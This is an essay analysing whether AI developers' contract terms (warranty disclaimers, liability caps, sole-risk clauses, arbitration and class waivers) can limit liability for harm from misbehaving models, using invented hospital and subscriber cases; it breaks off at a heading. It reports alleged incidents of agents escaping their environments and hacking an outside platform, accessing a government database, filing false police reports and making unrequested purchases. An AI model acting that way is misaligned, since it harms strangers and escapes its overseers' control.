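# Can AI developers contract away responsibility for catastrophic model misbehaviour?

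## Who could be harmed, and what liability they could claim

Companies that train large AI models supply them to the public and to other businesses under standard contracts. These commonly contain exculpatory clauses, also called waivers, which remove or reduce one party's liability for harm it causes. Some are liability caps, which limit damages, often to the customer's fees for the last twelve months. Others are indemnities, in which one party promises to pay claims that outsiders bring against the other. Software sellers have used terms like these for decades, and few people minded when the worst likely outcome was a crashed spreadsheet. AI models now act inside other people's computer systems, sometimes unsupervised, and a single failure could cost far more than any customer has paid in fees.

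What a waiver achieves depends on who got hurt, and on what claim that person would have had without it.

### From developer to stranger

The developer is the company that trains and supplies a model. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the usual ways of supplying one. Most leading developers keep the model on machines they control and offer access through an app, such as a chatbot, or through an API, an interface that lets another company's software send the model requests and receive answers. The developer can then monitor for problems, correct the model and end a customer's access. A developer can instead publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then copy or alter the model, and the developer cannot monitor or repair the copies. Developers also run their most powerful models in-house, mainly to speed up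 their own research, so a model can harm outsiders before anyone has bought it.

A deployer is a business that builds the developer's model into its own product or operations. Users are the people who use a product from either company. Strangers are people or firms that suffer harm and have no contract with the developer, such as a firm whose server an agent breaks into. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.) Many users are strangers without knowing it, because someone who buys software from a deployer may have agreed only to the deployer's terms.

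An AI model cannot itself be liable for harm, so any claim has to name a person or a company. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares the model's legal position to that of a dog, which can injure people but cannot be responsible for the damage. Ramakrishnan notes that a California statute stops defendants from pleading the AI's autonomy as a defence to civil liability.

Which company should pay is much less settled. Stanciuc (2026), summarising Bloomberg's reporting in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, writes that it is unclear whether the developer or the deployer is to blame when an agent goes rogue. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could commit what would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable. That possibility matters for waivers because a clause can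 only take away a claim that someone would otherwise have.

### Contract and tort

People can sue in contract when somebody breaks a promise to them. Tort law covers civil wrongs, such as negligence, that create liability even without a promise. Much of the American law on waivers comes from California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. The state's Civil Code requires every person, "without contract", to avoid injuring other people or their property. Justice Liu (2025) relied on that provision in *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc.*, writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court. Liu wrote that contract law enforces the promises of individual parties, while tort law vindicates social policy.

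When two parties create a duty by contract, it makes sense to let them agree on the damages for breaching it too, and courts mostly do. Tort duties exist independently of the contract and protect everyone, so courts look more closely at private agreements that reduce them. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the California Supreme Court described a conflict between people's freedom to limit their future liability and the aims of maintaining a reasonable standard of care and making wrongdoers, rather than the community at large, compensate the injured.

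A good deal of AI harm could fall into a gap between contract and tort. Under the economic loss rule, a person usually cannot recover purely financial loss in tort. Someone who already has a contract with the defendant must show harm "above and beyond a broken contractual promise", in words Liu quoted from an earlier case. Someone without a contract faces a similar obstacle, because negligence law imposes a duty to guard against financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer after malfunctioning through its developer's carelessness. Under existing negligence doctrine, neither the developer nor anyone else would be liable. Ramakrishnan calls this a remedial black hole and proposes that courts close it by recognising a new duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if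 a person did it.

### Fault, and liability without it

Tort law distinguishes degrees of fault, and courts allow waivers of liability for some but not others. The California Supreme Court defines ordinary negligence as a failure to use the care that a reasonable person would use in similar circumstances to protect others from harm. Gross negligence is either a "want of even scant care" or an extreme departure from ordinary conduct. Reckless or wanton conduct is worse, because the person deliberately does something that they know, or should know, is highly likely to cause harm, even if they don't want to hurt anyone. Wilful injury is harm done on purpose. Some American states use "gross negligence" to mean reckless conduct, so the same contract can have different effects in different states.

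Suppose an AI agent has permission to edit customers' records. If the developer tested it but skipped a check that any careful company would have run, that looks like ordinary negligence. If the developer released it without any test of what it does to live records, that might be gross negligence. If engineers had watched it wipe records in trials and managers shipped it anyway, a claimant could argue recklessness. Wilful injury, in its plain meaning, hardly fits, because developers do not want their models to destroy customers' data.

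Negligence also depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건* (Jeong, 2026) is a Korean account of an October 2026 New York Times report on lawyers' views of this question. The lawyers said that victims have grounds for a claim if a company knew of a risk and took no proper steps, but that negligence is hard to prove if the behaviour surprised even the developer. I expect this defence to weaken, since every publicised incident makes similar ones easier to foresee.

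Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. The main example, according to *Insuring emerging risks* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025), is that commercial sellers are strictly liable for certain injuries their products cause. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) traces this rule to the mid-twentieth century, when tort law adapted to the difficulty injured people had in proving what went wrong inside a manufacturer's business. People hurt by an AI model have the same difficulty, because the developer holds the evidence about training and testing.

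Whether they get the benefit of the rule depends on whether a model is a "product". No state court has clearly decided if software is a product or a service, and Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Recent cases have left the point open:

- In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about a chatbot, Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the court let claims of defective design go ahead without settling the product question. The parties then settled.
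- In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, but according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* the court would not extend product liability to the platforms.
- Twelve claims over psychological harm from ChatGPT, which the National Law Review describes as product liability cases, have been before one San Francisco court since February 2026.

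Even a clear ruling for the claimants would leave some harms uncovered. Product liability applies to commercial sale or distribution, so Ramakrishnan expects it not to cover harm from a developer's in-house use, stolen weights or many open releases.

### Compensation and punishment

Compensatory damages cover the claimant's actual loss. Punitive damages are added to punish the wrongdoer and discourage similar conduct, according to California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3940. Punitive Damages* (2025). They are hard to get because the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 3294* allows them only for claims that do not arise from contract, and requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. A company does not owe them merely because an employee acted maliciously; it must, for instance, have authorised or ratified the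 conduct. A model is not an employee, so a claimant would presumably have to prove malice by the people who built or released it.

Punitive damages are unavailable for breach of contract alone, even if the breach was malicious. A customer whose only claim is in contract can therefore never recover more than the loss, and a liability cap may reduce that amount much further.

### Misbehaviour and misuse

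Catastrophic model misbehaviour means very large harm caused by a model acting in ways its developer did not intend. There is no agreed threshold for "very large", but *California SB 53* (2025), a statute on safety planning and incident reporting by developers of the most advanced models, sets one in its definition of "catastrophic risk". Under that definition, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy or damage property at a cost of over $1 billion. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

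Helping someone make a weapon is misuse, because a person intends the harm and uses the model to cause it. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also separates malicious use from malfunctions, in which a system fails or operates outside its intended parameters, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The difference affects who can fairly be held liable. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice learns to hack and empties a crypto wallet. The hacker is the obvious wrongdoer, and it seems implausible to hold the developer liable simply for releasing a model that teaches well. If a model breaks into the wallet unprompted, there is no human thief to blame instead of the developer.

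Some accidents are borderline cases. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university takes a copy of a model's weights and carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Nobody meant any harm, but the fault lies with the university rather than the developer.

Misbehaviour on a smaller scale has already happened. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in November by four advocacy groups, alleges that in July hundreds of agents escaped their protected environments at OpenAI and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. It also lists unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These are allegations, but Stanciuc reports that Anthropic has disclosed that its models sent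 police a fake tip during testing. Woodrow Hartzog, a Boston University law professor quoted by Jeong, thinks that no incident has yet been big enough to threaten a company's existence, but that one could well come.

### Two invented accidents

Two made-up accidents, each costing $2 billion, make the rules easier to test.

In the hospital case, a deployer sells software to hospitals and pays the developer $3 million a year for API access. The model, acting as an agent, corrupts the hospitals' systems. In the subscriber case, 2 million people pay the developer $20 a month for an assistant, and its misbehaviour costs each of them $1,000. This has happened on a tiny scale. Ramakrishnan mentions an OpenAI agent that bought $31 of eggs on its user's credit card without being told to.

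| Who loses | Amount | Kind of loss | Contract with the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital case: the deployer | $40 million | Its own business loss | Yes |
| Hospital case: the hospitals | $460 million | Purely financial | No, only with the deployer |
| Hospital case: patients and other strangers | $1.5 billion | Injury and property damage | No |
| Subscriber case: 2 million subscribers | $2 billion | $1,000 each | Yes |

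In the hospital case, only the deployer, which bears 2% of the loss, has a contract with the developer. The hospitals can sue the deployer in contract, but a negligence claim against the developer might fail under the economic loss rule even without a waiver. Patients have the strongest legal position because negligence plainly covers physical injury, but they still have to prove carelessness unless a court treats the model as a product.

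Suing the deployer instead would recover little for any of them. The deployer has $100 million left to meet claims, while hospitals, patients and other third parties have lost $1.96 billion. If they all sued and won, they would get about five cents on the dollar. Beyond that $100 million the deployer is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay what a court would award, so anyone who wants full compensation has to recover money from the developer.

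Every subscriber, by contrast, has a contract with the developer. The contract's terms are an obstacle to recovering any of the $2 billion, and few people would hire a lawyer to recover $1,000.

Whether developers can contract away responsibility depends on three questions. The first is whom a clause binds. This settles most of the hospital case, because nearly all the loss falls on people who never agreed to the developer's terms. The second is whether a court will enforce the clause against those it does bind. This affects whether the subscribers can recover their money, and the answer may depend on how careless the developer was. The third is whether the clause changes what developers do before any accident, in particular how much they spend on making models behave as intended. A clause could still deter people from suing even if it would fail in court, while a fully enforceable one could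 make little difference to a company that strangers can sue anyway.

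## The clauses in AI companies' terms

Developers use five kinds of clause to reduce what they owe their customers. A warranty disclaimer withdraws promises about quality. An exclusion of consequential loss rules out compensation for whole kinds of damage, such as lost profits, while a liability cap limits the total a customer can recover. A "sole risk" clause makes the customer responsible for what happens when they use the model, and a use restriction forbids some uses. The same contract often contains all five, and a developer facing a claim can rely on several at once.

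Customers usually accept these clauses online, as part of standard terms. A large deployer may have negotiated better terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover business use of its API, allow amendments signed by both sides. Outsiders seldom see these amendments.

### Warranty disclaimers

A warranty is a promise about the quality of what a seller supplies. Sellers make some warranties expressly, and the law adds others, called implied warranties, unless the contract removes them. The warranty of merchantability means roughly that a product does what products of its kind ordinarily do. The warranty of fitness for a particular purpose means that the product suits a need the seller knew the buyer had.

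Under its *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users of ChatGPT, OpenAI supplies its services "as is" and does not promise that they will be accurate or that users' content will not be "lost or altered". Anthropic supplies its API "as is" and "as available", so a company that deploys the model in a hospital has no promise that it will be running when the hospital needs it.

OpenAI's business customers get slightly more. In the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation "in all material respects". The deployer in the hospital case could look for a page describing how the agent handles records, and argue that the agent did something else. That argument would work only if the documentation happened to cover the behaviour that went wrong. The same agreement rules out any liability for beta features. OpenAI's *Service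 terms* (2026), updated in November, still offer beta features without a warranty, so a deployer that builds on the preview of a new agent is in a weaker position than one that waits for the finished version.

A warranty disclaimer only removes claims about broken promises. A customer can still sue for negligence under tort law, which requires no warranty, so developers also limit the damages.

### Exclusions and caps

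Consequential loss is loss that a failure causes indirectly, through its effect on the customer's other affairs. If an accounting program breaks down, the wasted licence fee is a direct loss, while a contract lost because invoices went out late is a consequential one. The line between the two is hard to draw, so developers also list particular losses. Anthropic's list for businesses includes lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data. OpenAI's list for consumers is similar, and ends with "other losses". Both include loss of data, which is one of the likelier harms from a misbehaving agent.

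In the hospital case, the exclusion could matter more than the cap. Suppose $39 million of the deployer's $40 million loss is lost customers and revenue, and $1 million is the cost of repairing its systems. Under Anthropic's terms, the exclusion removes the $39 million, so the deployer can claim at most $1 million, which is below the cap. The deployer might argue that because the terms exclude consequential damages "including lost profits", it can still recover profits lost as a direct result of the failure. If that argument succeeded for the full $39 million, the cap would still limit the award to $3 million.

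OpenAI and Anthropic both cap their liability to business customers at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. For consumers, OpenAI's cap is the greater of twelve months' payments and $100, while Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set the cap at six months' payments.

| Terms | Cap | Exception for gross negligence? | Most the customer could recover for ordinary negligence |
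|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business | 12 months' payments | Yes | $3 million of the deployer's $40 million |
| Anthropic, business | 12 months' fees | No | $3 million of the deployer's $40 million |
| OpenAI, consumer | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | No | $240 of each subscriber's $1,000 |
| Anthropic, consumer | 6 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | No | $120 of each subscriber's $1,000 |

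A cap of this kind depends on the developer's income, not on the size of the damage. If all 2 million subscribers recovered the maximum under OpenAI's terms, the developer would pay them $480 million, the same amount they had paid it over the past year. They would bear the other $1.52 billion. The deployer can recover at most $3 million, whether it loses $40 million or $400 million. If it had signed up only a month before the accident, it could recover no more than the $250,000 it had paid, even though the agent had the same access to the hospitals' systems.

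Anthropic tells consumers that it would not offer its services without these limits. That is hard to believe for scattered accidents. If one subscriber in a thousand lost $1,000 each year, the average cost would be $1 per subscriber, which a company charging $240 a year could absorb. The claim is more plausible for catastrophes, because all the subscribers depend on the same model and could all lose $1,000 in the same week. Without the cap, a developer with two million subscribers would then owe them $2 billion, against $480 million in annual revenue from them. The cap leaves most of that loss with the subscribers, who had no say in how carefully the developer tested the model.

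Read literally, Anthropic's consumer terms exclude all damages, including "direct" ones. The cap on liability would then apply only if a court refused to enforce the exclusion. Lawyers often draft a very broad clause and add a more modest one as a fallback.

The companies also differ in which claims they cap. Anthropic applies the business cap "regardless of the form of action", and names negligence and strict product liability. OpenAI limits its liability "under these terms" and does not mention negligence in that clause. A subscriber suing OpenAI could argue that a negligence claim arises under general tort law and so falls outside the cap, an argument that Anthropic's wording rules out.

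Both companies apply their limits even if they were warned that such damage was possible. So even if publicised incidents make negligence easier to prove, a capped customer still recovers the same $240 or $3 million.

### The exception for gross negligence

OpenAI treats its business customers better in one respect, because neither the exclusion nor the cap in the May 2025 agreement applies to "a party's gross negligence or willful misconduct". ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports in *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) that the version in force since January 2026 has the same exception to the cap. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an earlier version of the agreement, already included the exception.

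This could let the deployer claim the full $40 million if it proved that the developer had released the agent without ever testing what it does to live records, and that doing so was gross negligence. On Anthropic's business terms, the deployer's claim on the same facts would be limited to $3 million, unless the law overrode the cap.

The exception covers misconduct by a party to the contract, and a model is not a party. If an agent deliberately wiped records, to the extent that a model can act deliberately, the cap would still apply unless people at the company had behaved badly enough to trigger the exception. The exception may also add little to OpenAI's liability, if courts would refuse to enforce a cap against gross negligence anyway.

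The May 2025 agreement has a narrower exception for security. If OpenAI breaks its own security commitments, the exclusion of consequential loss no longer applies, but the cap still does. The deployer could then claim lost profits, but no more than $3 million in total.

OpenAI's limit on liability to individual subscribers has no exception for gross negligence. Google's consumer terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, do not limit liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

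### "Sole risk" clauses and agents

OpenAI's consumer users agree that any use of the model's output is "at your sole risk". This made some sense when the output was only text, because a person could read an answer and decide whether to act on it. Agents can act before anyone reads their output, and developers have extended their clauses to cover those actions.

Under Anthropic's consumer terms, users bear the risk of using "Actions", which include software manipulation, data processing and system interactions. Subscribers also acknowledge that actions may not "operate as you intended", which is close to a definition of misalignment. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) make the customer "solely responsible for the actions and tasks performed by the service". That includes deciding what data and systems the agent can reach, and supervising it in live use. OpenAI's November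 2026 terms make users responsible for what Dots, its personal agents, do on their behalf, and for supervision that suits the task and its possible consequences. Dots can make purchases, and if one buys the wrong thing, the user must raise the error with the bank or payment provider.

Small differences in wording could matter a great deal. Suppose a subscriber asks an agent to find a cheap flight, and the agent breaks into an airline's server. OpenAI holds users responsible for what agents do "on your behalf", and Anthropic uses the same phrase to define actions. The subscriber could argue that the agent didn't break into the server on their behalf, because they only asked for a flight. Google's clause doesn't contain the phrase, so its customer has taken responsibility for whatever the agent does, including things nobody asked for.

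A sole-risk clause specifies no amount of money and often no legal claim. In a dispute, the developer would probably use it to argue that the customer knew the agent might misbehave and accepted the risk, or that the customer supervised the agent badly. The second argument could seriously weaken the deployer's position in the hospital case. If the deployer let the agent edit live records without approval or backups, the developer can argue that the deployer had accepted the job of supervising the agent and failed at it.

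### Use restrictions

A use restriction limits what the customer may do but doesn't settle what the developer would owe if something went wrong. Google forbids using the Gemini API in clinical practice or to give medical advice. Customers who connect its robotics models to machines do so "completely at [their] own risk" and must keep the models out of safety-critical work in fields such as healthcare and transport. Google warns them that the models may act unpredictably.

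OpenAI is less strict. It says its services are "not intended" for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and leaves customers to comply with the law on medical uses. It also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, whose users must exercise independent professional judgment about patients and not rely primarily or solely on the model's output.

If the developer in the hospital case had Google's terms, much would depend on what the deployer's software did. Software that updates medication lists probably relates to clinical practice, unlike software that schedules cleaners. If so, the deployer would have been in breach of contract from the day it launched, and the developer could answer its claim by pointing out that it had never agreed to supply a model for this work. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a customer that breaks the use restrictions also loses the protection of the exclusion, so OpenAI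 could claim its own lost profits from the deployer. A breach may also trigger an indemnity.

Unlike the other clauses, a use restriction could prevent an accident, provided the developer looks for forbidden uses and stops them. If a hospital software company pays the developer $3 million a year and the developer never asks what the software does, the restriction doesn't protect patients. It only lets the developer blame the company if patients are harmed.

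### How common these clauses are

Narayanan (2024), in *Decoding the Digital Fine Print*, looked for the terms of 86 generative AI companies with more than 50 employees and found them for 64. All 64 disclaimed warranties, and 60 had clauses limiting liability. The figures do not separate caps on liability from exclusions of it. They are about two years old, but there is no reason to think developers have become more generous since.

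AI companies are not unusual in this. ConductAtlas classifies OpenAI's exceptions to its cap as a type of clause that it has found on 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks. The category is broad enough to include a flat disclaimer by Teladoc, a telehealth company. Still, the count suggests that AI developers adopted terms that online businesses already used, then added language about agents.

Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, studied six services more closely: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat, the chatbot of the French developer Mistral. They archived 21 documents in November 2025 and answered 59 questions about each service from the position of a consumer in the EU. Two people annotated each service's terms and then compared their answers. In 57 cases one reported something the other had not, and in 29 they reported different things. An adjudicator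 with experience of legal terms settled these differences. Ordinary customers can hardly be expected to know what they have agreed to if trained annotators with a list of questions differ this often.

The terms of all six services disclaimed warranties and gave no assurance of accuracy, performance or stability. All six made users liable for both their inputs and the model's outputs, and no provider accepted liability for either. Much of this concerns content, such as output that infringes copyright, so the counts are weaker evidence about liability for agents that damage other people's systems. One clause in Mistral's terms bears directly on accidents, because it prohibited the "customer" from reporting a serious incident to an authority unless AI law required it.

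Pandit and colleagues object that users cannot meet the responsibilities these terms give them. The company chooses the training data, configures the model and adds its own instructions, called a system prompt, to whatever the user types. A user who gets a harmful output can only change the input, which may not help. The objection is strong for the subscribers, who could have done little to prevent a $1,000 loss except not subscribe. It is weaker for the deployer, which could have restricted the agent's permissions, kept backups and required a person to approve deletions.

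Coding tools are useful for studying terms on agents because they already make changes across whole programs with little supervision. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) reports a close reading of 14 documents from nine such tools, accessed in February 2026. Two researchers sorted the clauses by subject, including ownership, liability and use of data. The study is qualitative and gives few counts, but it found that providers consistently assign the output to users and make them responsible for whether it is correct, safe and legal. GitHub, for instance, makes users responsible for ensuring that Copilot's suggestions don't break the law or infringe anyone's rights. Replit, which sells a coding platform, warns that its AI's code may be wrong and accepts no liability for accuracy.

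Treude mainly criticises these terms for treating whatever an agent does as an extension of the user's intent, no matter how much the agent decided on its own. This is tolerable for a tool that suggests the next line of code, but much less so for one that rewrites a program overnight, because the clause's premise that a person was in charge may be false.

Both recent studies cover consumer terms better than business terms. Pandit and colleagues left out enterprise services, and Treude's documents do not include OpenAI's business agreement or Anthropic's commercial terms. Both studies therefore missed OpenAI's exception for gross negligence and are a poor guide to what the deployer in the hospital case would have signed.

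### "To the maximum extent permitted by law"

Developers attach this phrase, or something close to it, to most of their limits. Suppose a state forbids companies to limit their liability for gross negligence. A clause that caps all liability at $240, with no qualification, conflicts with that rule, and a court might strike out the whole clause. The developer would then have no cap even for ordinary negligence. With the phrase included, the developer can argue that the clause never applied to gross negligence, so the court has no conflict to fix and the cap still applies to everything else.

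Other terms support the same result. OpenAI's consumer terms provide that if a court finds part of them unenforceable, that part still applies "to the maximum extent permissible" and the rest remains in force. Anthropic's terms also provide that an invalid term doesn't affect the others. Whether a court enforces these clauses depends on the law that governs the contract, which is generally California's for both companies' American customers.

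The phrase has an honest use, because a developer with customers in many countries cannot easily write separate terms for each. Both companies also warn consumers that some places do not allow these limits. But the phrase also means a developer risks little by claiming more protection than the law allows. If a court finds the clause too broad, the clause still applies as far as the law allows, and the developer is no worse off than if it had written a narrower one.

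Pandit and colleagues found that five of the six services they studied disclaimed warranties on an "as is" basis. Four of those qualified the disclaimer by reference to applicable law but did not explain what was applicable, so readers could not tell from the terms which limits were lawful where they lived. The fifth, DeepSeek, did not qualify its disclaimer and applied only Chinese law wherever the customer lived.

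A company with lawyers can work out which parts of the clause are still enforceable given the phrase. A subscriber who has lost $1,000 sees a $240 limit on liability in capital letters, followed by a warning that parts of the clause may not apply. Finding out whether the limit applies would cost the subscriber more than the $760 they could recover without it.

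## Who is bound by click-through terms

A $240 liability cap can bind only a subscriber who agreed to it. Almost nobody reads an app's terms before signing up, but a subscriber can legally agree to them without doing so. American courts ask whether a reasonable person would have noticed that there were terms, and whether the subscriber then did something that counted as accepting them.

### Notice and agreement

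Lawyers classify online contracts by how the customer accepts them. In a "clickwrap" contract, the customer ticks a box to agree. Courts routinely enforce clickwrap contracts. In a "browsewrap" contract, the website only links to its terms, often at the foot of a page, and treats anyone who uses the site as having accepted them. Courts are much more sceptical of browsewrap contracts. Many apps use an intermediate form called a "sign-in wrap", where a sentence near the sign-up button says that pressing it means agreeing to the terms.

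The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2026) applied California's test for sign-in wraps in a privacy dispute between a family and Roblox, an online gaming platform. The test requires that notice of the terms be reasonably conspicuous and that the customer do something that unambiguously shows agreement, such as clicking a button. Courts also consider the kind of transaction, because someone who expects a continuing relationship with a company is more likely to expect terms. The court ruled against the family on each point. A sentence in small white type directly under the "Sign Up" button mentioned the terms and their arbitration clause, and the court reasoned that people who download an app expect to keep using it.

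By that standard, the subscribers who pay $20 a month have almost certainly accepted the developer's terms, if the sign-up page was laid out properly. The deployer in the hospital case would find it even harder to deny accepting them, since few judges would believe that a company spending $3 million a year didn't know it had a contract.

Customers can be bound by terms they don't understand. They can still argue that a contract is unconscionable, but in California they must show both that the company obtained their agreement unfairly and that the terms themselves are unfair. A strong showing on one can make up for a weak showing on the other. Take-it-or-leave-it terms always meet the first requirement to some degree, but the customer must still show that the terms themselves are unfair. The family in the Roblox case complained about the arbitration terms in general without citing the clauses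 it objected to, and the court declined to make the argument for it.

### Arbitration clauses and class waivers

An arbitration clause requires the customer to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and a class-action waiver bars the customer from joining other customers in a single lawsuit. The terms of Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional and historical characters, contain both. ConductAtlas reports that users have 30 days to opt out of arbitration.

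Neither clause changes the developer's legal duty. An arbitrator is supposed to apply the same law of negligence as a judge, and without a cap a subscriber who wins should receive the full $1,000. A cap reduces what a successful claim is worth, whereas these clauses change who decides it and what it costs to bring. For small losses spread over many people, the cost can matter more. Suppose that only one subscriber in a hundred would bother to bring a claim alone:

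| Terms | All 2 million subscribers recover through a class action | 1% of subscribers claim individually |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $2 billion | $20 million |
| $240 cap | $480 million | $4.8 million |

On these figures, the class waiver saves the developer far more than the cap does. The comparison overstates what class actions recover, since they usually settle for less than the full loss, but a settlement at a tenth of the loss would still be $200 million.

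Character.AI's terms let users take qualifying claims to small claims court, where suing is cheap, but a subscriber would still have to prove carelessness to win $1,000.

Arbitration can also cost the company more than the subscribers lost. If the developer had to pay $2,000 in fees for each case and 20,000 subscribers filed together, it would owe $40 million, twice their total losses. Companies know this, and the Roblox family complained that the platform's terms put "throttles" on mass arbitration.

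Arbitration is usually private, and one arbitrator's decision doesn't bind the next. A subscriber who proves that the developer should have foreseen a certain kind of misbehaviour may win $1,000 without making it easier for the next victim to prove the same thing.

The Federal Arbitration Act makes arbitration agreements as enforceable as other contracts and limits states' power to ban them. Many companies add a delegation clause, which lets the arbitrator decide whether the arbitration clause is valid and covers the dispute, so a customer may have to raise those objections in arbitration. Roblox's 2023 terms left those questions to a court, but its 2025 terms gave them to the arbitrator. The judge therefore decided whether the family had to arbitrate its older claims and left the same question about the newer ones to an arbitrator.

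### Children

In California a minor can make a contract much as an adult can, but may later disaffirm (cancel) it. This requires no special wording, and filing a lawsuit can be enough. Disaffirming removes the liability cap along with the rest of the contract, but the minor can still sue for negligence. A 16-year-old subscriber who lost $1,000 could in principle claim all of it, while an adult could claim only $240.

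However, the right is easy to lose. The child in the Roblox case kept using the platform until September 2025, months after her family had sued, and the court held that she could not keep the benefits of a contract while rejecting its obligations. Her parents had also opened accounts and supervised her use, so the court thought it fair to hold her to their agreement as well.

A delegation clause can also send the question to an arbitrator instead of a judge. At least two federal appeals courts have treated youth as a defence against an existing contract, which an arbitrator can consider, rather than as proof that no contract was made. Maatman, Anderson and Bork, in *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration*, describe how far one judge took this approach in December 2025. A girl had opened an account with a mobile game whose sign-up screen asked her to confirm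 that she was over 18. Her lawyers later wrote to the company to disaffirm "all contracts" with it. The judge sent the matter to an arbitrator because the letter attacked the contract as a whole and did not specifically challenge the delegation clause. The judge distinguished an earlier California case in which a minor had disaffirmed "any" contract. It seems absurd for a child's access to a court to depend on whether a lawyer wrote "any" or "all", but the practical effect may be small because lawyers can mention the delegation clause in their next letter.

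### The Texas case against Character.AI

In December 2024 two mothers sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in a Texas federal court on behalf of their children, then aged 17 and 11. One of the mothers, A.F., later described the case to a US Senate subcommittee and attached the court papers (*Testimony of A.F*, 2025). She alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had encouraged her son to mutilate himself and told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time.

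In March 2025, Character.AI asked the court to send both children's claims to arbitration. According to its motion, the boy had ticked a box accepting its terms in July 2023, when he was 15, and a year later the girl had pressed a sign-up button next to a link to the terms. The company argued that parents who sue on a child's behalf are bound by the child's agreement, and that only an arbitrator could decide whether the children had disaffirmed it.

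The company also argued that the children had lost the right to disaffirm because they meant to keep using the app. As evidence, it cited the mothers' complaint, in which they wrote that the boy would return to the app "the first chance he gets". They had meant this to show how badly the app had affected him. The company added that addiction, which it disputed, would make no difference. If that argument is right, a child will find it harder to escape a product's terms when the product is more compulsive.

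MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025) reports that Google and the founders also wanted arbitration, although they were not parties to the terms. Outsiders to a contract can't always invoke its terms. In September 2026 Microsoft failed to force ChatGPT users' antitrust claims into arbitration, as Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports. The Texas parents argued that the clause was "buried" in the terms and unenforceable against children, but let an arbitrator decide because they felt they had "no practical choice". A.F. told the Senate that Character.AI had threatened years of appeals if the parents refused, and then wouldn't take part in the arbitration once they had started it.

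She also said that the contract "caps Character.AI's liability at $100". The company denies asserting that limit in her case, and in its March 2025 motion it sought only arbitration and didn't mention $100. Both accounts can be true, because a contract can contain a cap that the company hasn't invoked. ConductAtlas describes such a cap in Character.AI's terms, set at $100 or what the user has paid. A parent who read it might well drop a claim before the company had to invoke it.

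*Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge lifted the stay on one child's claims in October 2025. The child's side had told the court that an arbitrator had found the claims outside the arbitration clause. Settling whether the case belonged in court or arbitration had taken ten months, and nobody had yet decided whether the cap was valid or whether the company had been negligent.

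### When the user has died

The law firm Tyson & Mendes, in an account of the Raine lawsuit against OpenAI, distinguishes two kinds of claim that can follow a death. A survival claim is one the dead person could have brought had they lived, so the estate generally inherits it along with any terms the person accepted. A wrongful-death claim is for the family's own losses, such as funeral costs and the loss of companionship.

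In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), a California appeal court held that terms a person accepted before dying can defeat their family's wrongful-death claim, even though the family signed nothing. A 19-year-old had died on a YMCA scuba-diving course after signing a release in which he accepted the risks and gave up claims for negligence. The court agreed that he could not sign away his parents' claim, but they lost because a wrongful-death claim requires a wrong against the person who died. By accepting the risk of the organisers' negligence, he had released them from their duty of care towards him, so there was no wrong for his parents to sue over.

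This reasoning fits a complete waiver of negligence better than it fits a cap. A cap leaves the duty in place and limits only the damages, so a dead subscriber's family could argue that the $240 limit applies to the estate's claim but not to their own. A "sole risk" clause looks more like what the diver signed, but it would be a much weaker defence if it mentioned neither negligence nor death.

Arbitration clauses follow a different rule. California treats a wrongful-death claim as the family's own, so its courts have generally not required families to arbitrate under a contract the dead person agreed to. The main exception is medical malpractice, which the California Supreme Court recognised in *Ruiz v. Podolsky* (2010). Texas treats the family's claim as derived from the dead person's, and its Supreme Court held in *In re Labatt Food Service* (2009) that the family must arbitrate if the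 dead person would have had to.

When a minor dies, California's Family Code allows the minor's heirs or personal representative to disaffirm the minor's contracts, which gives families another way to challenge all these clauses. The continued-use argument that defeated the Roblox family would be hard to make against them.

### Raine v. OpenAI

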